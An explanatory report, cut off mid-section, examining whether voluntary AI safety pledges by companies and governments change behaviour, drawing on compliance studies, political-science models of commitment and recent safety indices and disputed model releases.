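# Do Public AI Safety Commitments Change Behaviour, and What Does Inconsistency Do to Them?

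## What is a public safety commitment, and how can its effect be measured?

A public safety commitment is a public statement by a company or government of what it will or will not do to limit some danger. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have issued many since 2023. They have promised to test their models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT) for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on those tests and, in some cases, to stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. Governments have also made commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the close of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks.

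Breaking most of these promises carries no legal penalty, so it is unclear whether making one changes what the speaker then does. It is also unclear what happens to a promise's influence if the speaker keeps it inconsistently, weakens it or drops it. AI companies have a record of only a few years. States have signed arms and environmental treaties for much longer, and whole industries have run voluntary programmes, so much of the better-measured evidence comes from outside AI.

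### Promises, threats and condemnations

A pledge is a commitment that no law compels the speaker to make, often one that several companies or states sign together. A threat is a statement that the speaker will penalise another party unless it does as the speaker wants. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategy between states, distinguishes threats from promises by when they burden the speaker. A threat does so if it fails, because the speaker must then carry it out, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds, because the speaker must then keep it. The speaker therefore tends to benefit from a promise before having to keep it. A company that promises to halt work on a dangerous model gains goodwill on the day of the announcement, but bears the burden of halting work years later, if at all.

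Condemnation is a public judgement that someone else's conduct is wrong. A government that condemns another country's weapons test has not promised anything about its own tests, though listeners may well hold it to the same standard.

Commitments vary in how specific they are, which affects whether they could change behaviour. The companies that signed up at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, so anyone could check whether they had done it by then. In 2023, companies made a vaguer promise to the White House, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given company had done so.

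A commitment may also be unilateral or conditional. A company that says "we will stop at this danger level" has made a unilateral commitment, which holds whatever others do. Adding "if our main rivals do" makes the commitment conditional, so the company can carry on without breaking its promise if those rivals carry on.

A commitment can be precise even if outsiders cannot check it. For example, a company can promise exact internal security measures that the public has no way of seeing. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Fortune (2023) noted that some called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, describes self-reporting as the only accountability mechanism behind the AI companies' voluntary commitments.

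The last feature is legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. This gives some legal weight to what was a voluntary document, although the company still writes much of its content and may amend it.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sorts international agreements in a similar way. It rates them by degree on three dimensions: obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (whether the required conduct is unambiguous) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret and apply the rule). These vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on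 security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization because including it would have made it impossible to ask whether harder law produces more compliance. The same caution applies to AI pledges, since strict wording does not by itself show that a pledge affects conduct.

### The main AI commitments

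The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted that July. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, meaning that testers inside and outside the company try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and to cover risks including biological and cyber ones. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies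 intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at Seoul in May 2024, with 16 initial signatories from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Europe. A "frontier" model here is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced in existence. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other trusted actors "as appropriate". They promised to be open with the public about all this, except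 where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Each Seoul signatory owes the public a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. What a company must do under these policies usually depends on what its model can do. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold,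 the safeguards must be in place during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

### How commitments become inconsistent

The most familiar case is partial compliance, where the speaker does some of what it promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score the 16 signatories of the White House commitments. The average score was 52 per cent.

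Convenient reinterpretation means reading a commitment's unchanged words in a way that requires less of the speaker. The White House text leaves plenty of room for this. Where its commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it means July 2023, a company that launches the world's second-best model in 2025 must red-team it. If it means the release date, that model falls outside the commitment, and a company that always trails slightly behind the leader might never have any obligations under it. Wang and colleagues point out that by September 2023 the wording had changed to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

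Companies sometimes change the wording of their commitments without telling readers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of company safety frameworks and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes, such as changes to what a commitment covers, when it applies or how strongly it binds. The accounts omitted 30 per cent of these changes and covered another 34 per cent only in general terms, for example by naming a class of commitments without saying whether they had been strengthened or weakened. On a strict standard that counts both groups as silent, 64 per cent of the changes were silent. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold that mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with one that referred to "historical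 rates", while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". On the same standard, 70 per cent of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, one author settled the disputes, and the coders disagreed most about where to draw the line between "announced" and "partially announced". A silent change also doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide it. But an auditor who works only from the current text will treat every silent change as part of the new baseline.

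In an announced weakening, the speaker says that it will now promise less and gives reasons, as Anthropic did when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain changes publicly, so a company can loosen its framework and still honour the Seoul terms on revision.

Withdrawal ends the commitment. The US government, for example, rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, although the companies' pledges to that administration formally remained in place. Governments can also send contradictory signals without withdrawing anything. A safety institute might urge companies to delay a release for testing while a trade ministry tells them to prioritise speed. Neither body has broken a commitment, but the companies have to guess which one represents government policy.

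### Compliance is not effect

Measuring a pledge's effect means comparing what its signatories did with what they would have done without it. Suppose that a group of firms pledges to cut emissions by 10 per cent over five years, and every firm does. If comparable firms that signed nothing cut their emissions by 9 per cent over the same years because fuel became more expensive, then even with perfect compliance, the pledge explains at most 1 percentage point of the signatories' cut.

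It may explain less than that. The gap between the groups has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the pledge + gap that would have existed anyway

If the signatories had already ordered cleaner equipment and would have cut 9.5 per cent without signing, the pledge accounts for half a point. Crediting it with the rest is a selection effect, the error of attributing to a pledge what its signatories would have done anyway. The ceiling of 1 point rests on the assumptions that the signatories were not worse placed to begin with and that the pledge did not change the other firms' behaviour. If the other firms made cuts to avoid looking bad beside the signatories, the comparison understates the effect.

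A pledge can also have a large effect when compliance is poor. If firms pledge a 30 per cent cut and achieve 15 per cent, while comparable firms that made no pledge achieve 2 per cent, the pledge was only half kept but may have changed the firms' behaviour a great deal.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this point against scholars of international law who had found that states generally comply with treaties, with little enforcement. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds as few as in a better-funded district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that an orchestra that rehearses less will pick easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years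 negotiating one they expect to violate. Downs and colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's "depth", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They also give a reason to expect shallow agreements where enforcement is weak. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. With the numbers they chose, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that cannot punish much will therefore sign modest treaties and keep them. Treaties may still change behaviour, but a high compliance rate is not enough to show that they do.

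Much the same difficulty arises with AI. Every company that Wang and colleagues scored had published reports of its models' capabilities, as the White House commitments require, but a company with a product to sell already has good reason to advertise what it can do. The July 2023 signatories also tended to outscore those that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Another possible explanation is regulatory threat, the prospect of binding rules if voluntary action falls short. A company that expects a law on safety testing may start testing early whether or not it has signed a commitment.

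Ideally, a researcher would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after the commitment. Hardly any such companies exist at the AI frontier, because most leading Western developers signed. A researcher can instead use the method Downs and colleagues suggest for treaties, which estimates what would have happened anyway from the situation at the time of signing or the trend before it. That estimate is likely to be rough in a field that changes as fast as AI.

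### Why disclosure is an imperfect stand-in for conduct

To estimate a commitment's effect, we need to know what the companies did, but outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only when its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. A zero therefore means that they didn't find sufficient evidence. The company may not have acted, or it may have acted without publishing what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company may have good security reasons to say little about how it guards its model weights.

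Points can also mislead. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they make no models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it credit for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So a change in a company's score over time could come from better conduct or from more thorough public communication.

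Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a report, for example after six months, on what each company did to fulfil each promise. This is partly so that readers can tell whether the company acted differently than it would have without the promise. The 2023 commitments did not require such a report.

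## Why would a public statement bind the actor who makes it?

If a voluntary safety pledge affects a company's conduct without a legal penalty, something else must deter the company from breaking it or make it difficult to break. Political scientists and economists have proposed several mechanisms, mostly with states and governments in mind, and each works only under certain conditions. Some sociologists expect a pledge to change an organisation's appearance but not its daily work.

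### Audience costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, give way or hold out for longer at any point. Giving way brings audience costs, which are losses imposed by those who watched the confrontation, and these grow the longer it continues in public. A leader who is bluffing therefore has more to lose as time passes, and each leader can learn from the other's persistence whether the other really prefers war to a settlement.

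Fearon was writing about threats, but similar reasoning can apply to promises. Suppose a company announces that it will test every model before release. If it then releases an untested model, some of the customers, staff and investors who heard the promise find out and penalise it, perhaps by resigning or buying elsewhere, and critics quote the promise against it. The company expects this, so it runs the tests.

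An audience won't hold an actor to a public statement if it never learns of the breach, doesn't care about it or has no way to punish it. It may even welcome the breach. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the country. Investors might likewise be pleased when a company drops a promise that was delaying its products.

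Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose that breaking a promise gains a company 100 and that exposure costs it 150. The company keeps the promise if

probability of exposure × cost of exposure > gain from breaking it

At a 50 per cent chance of exposure, the expected cost is 75, so the company breaks the promise, but at 80 per cent the expected cost is 120, so it keeps it. The decision changes at 100/150, or about 67 per cent. Better monitoring that raises the chance of exposure from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore not change the decision, but a further rise to 70 per cent would.

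The gain from breaking a promise also depends on what rivals do. A company may want to break its promise mainly because it is losing customers to unrestrained competitors. If those competitors hold back too and the gain falls to 40, the company keeps its promise even at a 50 per cent chance of exposure, because the expected loss of 75 is greater than the gain. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that AI development is a collective action problem of this kind, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices. But restraint by rivals could also raise the gain. If the first company to release a product captures most of the market, breaking the promise is most profitable when everyone else is waiting.

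The example assumes that the company makes a single decision, knows the numbers and cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that the gain from breaking the promise stays the same after the company makes it. Patell and Guest call the failure of this last assumption the "power shift" problem. Powerful AI could make that gain so large that ordinary audience costs would be trivial by comparison. In the example, if the gain rose to 200, the company would break its promise even if exposure were certain.

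### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. A company can say it will test its models whether or not it intends to, so the words alone don't help a listener tell whether it is sincere. A costly signal is a statement or action that an insincere speaker would be less willing to use because of what they would lose.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they suffer only if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this distinction to AI and lists public commitments to test and evaluate models as a way of tying hands.

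A company that donates a large sum to outside safety researchers has sunk a cost. The donation may show that it cares about safety, but the money is gone whether or not the company later keeps its promises, so the donation doesn't change its incentive to keep them. Tying hands does change that incentive, because it makes the consequences of breaking a promise worse for the company.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due in the future whatever happens. The speaker pays reducible costs now and can offset them later by following through. An AI company that builds a testing laboratory early has paid part of the cost of keeping a promise to test, which makes the promise cheaper to keep.

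Quek then ran four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, one for each kind of cost. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They learned what the threat cost X on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
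|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Three of the four kinds of cost made the threat no more credible when they were low. The slight dips in the middle column are not statistically significant. Reducible costs were the exception and helped even when low. Instalment costs did worst, as even high ones did not make the threat significantly more credible. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, and the speaker might also stop paying them.

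If these results carry over to safety pledges, a token penalty for breaking one would do little to make it believable. That is far from certain, because the participants judged threats between imaginary countries, and the study measured whether they believed a signal rather than whether anyone acted on one. The wording also seems to have mattered, since ratings within the no-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45.

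### Reputation in repeated dealings

The penalty for a breach can build up over years of lost cooperation. Suppose a government's cooperation is worth 30 a year to a company, and the government would withdraw it for five years after a breach. The company would then lose 150, as in the earlier example. If it expects to need the government for only two more years, it would lose 60. Reputation therefore restrains an actor less when the actor expects to need others less. Patell and Guest see this as a particular difficulty for a state that gains overwhelming power through AI, because other states might have little opportunity to hold it to account later.

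Reputation also depends on what observers infer from past conduct. Suppose an observer thinks that there is a 0.6 probability that a company is "committed" and a 0.4 probability that it is an "opportunist". Committed companies keep a costly promise 90 per cent of the time, and opportunists keep one 40 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the observer's belief after seeing the company keep one costly promise is

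(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70 ≈ 0.77

If the company breaks the promise instead, the calculation uses the rates at which each type breaks promises, 10 and 60 per cent:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2

One breach thus lowers the belief by 0.4, while one kept promise raises it by only about 0.17. After the breach, the company must keep three costly promises to bring the belief back above 0.6. The first raises it to 0.36, the second to 0.56 and the third to 0.74.

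The asymmetry comes from the rates chosen. An opportunist is six times as likely as a committed company to break a promise, while a committed company is only 2.25 times as likely as an opportunist to keep one. If committed companies also broke their promises fairly often, a breach would do less damage.

If the promise is easy to keep, opportunists might keep it 85 per cent of the time, and seeing the company keep it would then raise the observer's belief only from 0.6 to 0.61. If opportunists keep it as often as committed companies do, the belief doesn't change at all. A long record of publishing reports that the company would have published anyway is therefore weak evidence that it would honour a promise to halt development.

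The example also assumes that the observer sees every breach. If outsiders discover only half of them, an opportunist appears to keep its promises 70 per cent of the time and a committed company 95 per cent. One apparently kept promise then raises the observer's belief to 0.67 instead of 0.77. Poor monitoring therefore makes cheating safer and makes trust harder for an honest company to earn.

Finally, the example assumes that the company's type stays fixed and that each promise is an independent test of it. Patell and Guest point out that real actors change, because new people take over and existing leaders change their aims, which they call the "type shift" problem. Turnover weakens both good and bad reputations. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that new managers have taken over since the company kept its promise, and the observer would give any new managers the original 0.6. The observer's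 belief then falls from 0.77 to 0.73. After a breach, the same chance of turnover raises it from 0.2 to 0.3.

### Binding one's later self

An actor may want to bind itself because it expects to be tempted later to abandon its plan. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises when the best plan today includes a future action that will no longer look best when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even to a government that wants only the public good and understands the economy well.

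One of their examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build houses. The government says it will not pay for dams there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once there are houses on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and army engineers put up the dams. This happens even though the government's aims never changed and it was not short-sighted.

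In their two-period model, people's choices in period one depend partly on the policy they expect in period two. A government that chooses afresh in period two treats those earlier choices as fixed and ignores how expectations of its policy shaped them. An optimal plan would take that influence into account. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if expected policy doesn't affect period-one choices, or if changing those choices wouldn't affect welfare.

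Kydland and Prescott apply the argument to inflation with a simple equation:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant, and the natural rate is the level of unemployment when people forecast inflation correctly. If people expect no inflation, the government can reduce unemployment by creating some. People understand this temptation and come to expect inflation, so actual and expected inflation end up equal. Unemployment is then back at its natural rate but prices are still rising, so the government would do better if it were unable to create inflation.

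A promise to halt AI development at some danger level has a similar structure, since the company gains goodwill when it makes the promise and bears the burden of halting only later. If it reconsiders once a model reaches that level, it may well continue. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that an actor can gain by giving up its own later options, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Patell and Guest call actions that make breaking a commitment very difficult or impossible "foreclosure guarantees". By this standard, a safety policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes binds the company only weakly, although an open rewrite may still carry audience costs.

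Strict commitments also have drawbacks. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a river that seldom floods but one day sweeps away people's homes. Under a strict rule against bailouts, the innocent victims would get no help. Similarly, a company that binds itself to a poorly chosen danger threshold could have to halt harmless work, or continue dangerous work that the threshold doesn't cover.

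### Changing the organisation, or only its appearance

A pledge could also change a company's conduct from within, even if no outsider punishes a breach. To fulfil a promise to test its models, a company might hire testers, give them a budget and add a test to its release procedure. Skipping the test would then mean overruling the testers, who would have their own reasons to defend the promise. This mechanism fails if the testers have no say over releases, or if managers can quietly cut their budget.

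Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give reasons to expect public statements to bind less. They argue that organisations often adopt offices, policies and procedures because society regards these as marks of a proper organisation. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. But following them to the letter may conflict with working efficiently, and close inspection would expose the conflict. Organisations respond by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while letting daily practice differ from it.

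Meyer and Rowan describe several ways an organisation can keep its formal structure separate from its practices. It can leave its goals vague, delegate work to professionals whom managers rarely check, make inspection a formality, and measure activity instead of results. In their examples, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and schools produce students rather than learning. They expect organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices.

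Decoupling is easier where results are hard to judge. A school's teaching is much harder to assess than a car, which a customer can inspect. AI safety seems closer to schooling, since outsiders have no simple way to tell how dangerous a model is or how much a company's precautions have helped. A company could therefore have a detailed safety framework, a safety team and regular reports without ever changing a release because of them. A score based on published documents, like the one Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories, would not distinguish this company from one whose testers can stop a launch.

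Meyer and Rowan argued that staff who publicly display commitment to a policy also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", so they did not regard ceremony as mere fraud. A hollow policy might therefore lead people to take informal precautions that appear in no procedure. Their article supports these claims with reasoning and illustrations but doesn't measure how common decoupling is. To find out whether a company has decoupled its safety policy from its practice, one would want records of its decisions, such as how often a test result delayed a release and who could override it.

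### What experiments on individuals show

Psychologists can test the effect of commitments more directly by asking a random group of people to make one and comparing them with the rest. In the meta-analysis *Commitment and Behavior Change*, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) statistically pooled the results of studies of this kind on environmental behaviour, such as saving energy. They found that making a commitment tends to change behaviour, though they describe the evidence as mixed.

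Intentions affect behaviour less than their correlation with it might suggest. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they later do, which is large by the standards of the field. But some people who form an intention would have acted anyway, so the paper also cites a meta-analysis of experiments that changed people's intentions. In these experiments, a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, of 0.36 standard deviations.

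Announcing an intention can reduce effort. In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) asked 49 psychology students to write down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' intentions and told the others that the page was a mistake and would be thrown away. Students whose intentions were read later reported acting on them on an average of 1.9 days that week, compared with 2.7 days for the others. In a second experiment, law students who had said they would make the most of educational opportunities worked on legal cases for about 42 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their answer and 46 minutes if nobody had.

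Gollwitzer and colleagues explain this through identity. When other people recognise an aspiring lawyer's plan to study law, that person already feels a little more like a lawyer and has less need to study. Consistent with this explanation, the effect appeared only in people strongly committed to the identity. Among strongly committed aspiring clinical psychologists, those whose intention the experimenter had noticed watched a therapy video for 28 minutes, compared with 39 for the rest. Among weakly committed ones, the two groups barely differed.

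These experiments were small, and the comparison among strongly committed students included only 13 people. The intentions were often vague, and the experimenter who noticed them did not ask anyone to account for them later. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear if people stated specific standards that an audience could check. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding that commitments to particular environmental actions often work.

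Both findings concern a single person who makes a statement and then decides how hard to try, so neither transfers directly to organisations. In a company, an executive may make the promise while engineers who never agreed to it do the work, and a new executive may be in charge when the promise becomes hard to keep. Saving energy at home or studying for another ten minutes also has far lower stakes than delaying a major product. A company might well do less after winning praise for a pledge, but this could be because it already has the goodwill it wanted, even if nobody inside it feels that the job is done.

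## Have AI companies done what they pledged?

AI companies have kept some of their safety pledges and not others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The most thorough checks have covered the White House commitments of 2023 and the promise companies made at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Critics have also accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own frameworks when they released particular models, but the companies dispute these accusations.

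### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. They took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators directly from the commitments. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two members of the team separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76 per cent). The whole team discussed the rest until it settled on a score for each.

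Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues interpreted the promise to empower trust and safety teams as requiring company documents that identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard.

OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely:

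| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The paper reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on model-weight security, but its detailed table gives full marks to Palantir, one of the 11. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average score was 23 per cent.

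The 17 per cent is good evidence of poor disclosure but much weaker evidence of poor security, because a zero can reflect secrecy as well as inaction. Some signatories also build few models of their own and so have little to guard. But at least one company earned a point on each of the three indicators for weight security. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it has an insider-risk programme. Companies can therefore publish something about their security without giving much away, and most had not.

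Other scores may be too generous, because yes-or-no questions barely measure how well a company did something. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's view that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programmes excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mention this danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

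Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A rushed test can score the same as a careful one on a checklist that records only whether testing happened.

Companies can also be generous when judging their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met its commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared information it had not made public.

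The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 43 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the July group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap. The six highest scorers were all July signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent, close to the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the early signatories did well because of the kind of companies they were.

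### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen.

Nine of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by the deadline or in the months after it, according to an early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had only a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes this draft as largely placeholders and says that xAI published a more complete version in August 2025, six months late. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR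 counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, found that ten of the sixteen had not fully met the commitment, including Meta, which had published a framework. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, which it gave to Anthropic. Its count was harsher than METR's mainly because METR listed which documents existed, while the Midas Project judged whether they contained what the companies had promised.

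METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025: those of the original nine companies, xAI's completed version, and those of Magic and Nvidia, which had signed later. Two of the other signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The published frameworks may not commit a company to much. According to the Future of Life Institute, they rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would require a company to strengthen its safeguards. Earlier, in February 2025, the Midas Project found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

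Publishing a framework does not mean that a company has put it into practice. The Future of Life Institute's index lists Anthropic and Meta as having fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks, though Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to a survey. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing their frameworks two years after the Seoul summit.

### The AI Safety Index

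The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. It used company documents, research papers and news reports, and sent each company a survey, which five answered.

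A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

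Some of the findings concern what companies promised about testing. No company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model in the index makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The panel also criticised four companies for weakening or dropping pledges to pause.

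Some of the indicators behind the grades cover things a company may never have promised, such as limits on military work, so the grades are not compliance rates. Other indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey or for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

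The institute acknowledges other limits. It can't verify companies' official reports about themselves and has to assume they are truthful. It left out the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven disagreed.

The choice of reviewers may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. A panel with different views might have given Mistral a better grade, but Mistral would still have had no safety framework to assess.

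The index may become more useful as the institute repeats it, because readers can follow changes over time. It kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition. Since that edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half now take part, though few were interested at first. This is modest evidence of influence, but xAI answered the previous survey and did not answer this one.

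### Three disputed releases

A framework can also fail when a company has to apply it to a product it wants to release. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes three such cases.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models to be rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, the company may deploy a model with this rating only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

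OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it had no robust way of measuring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

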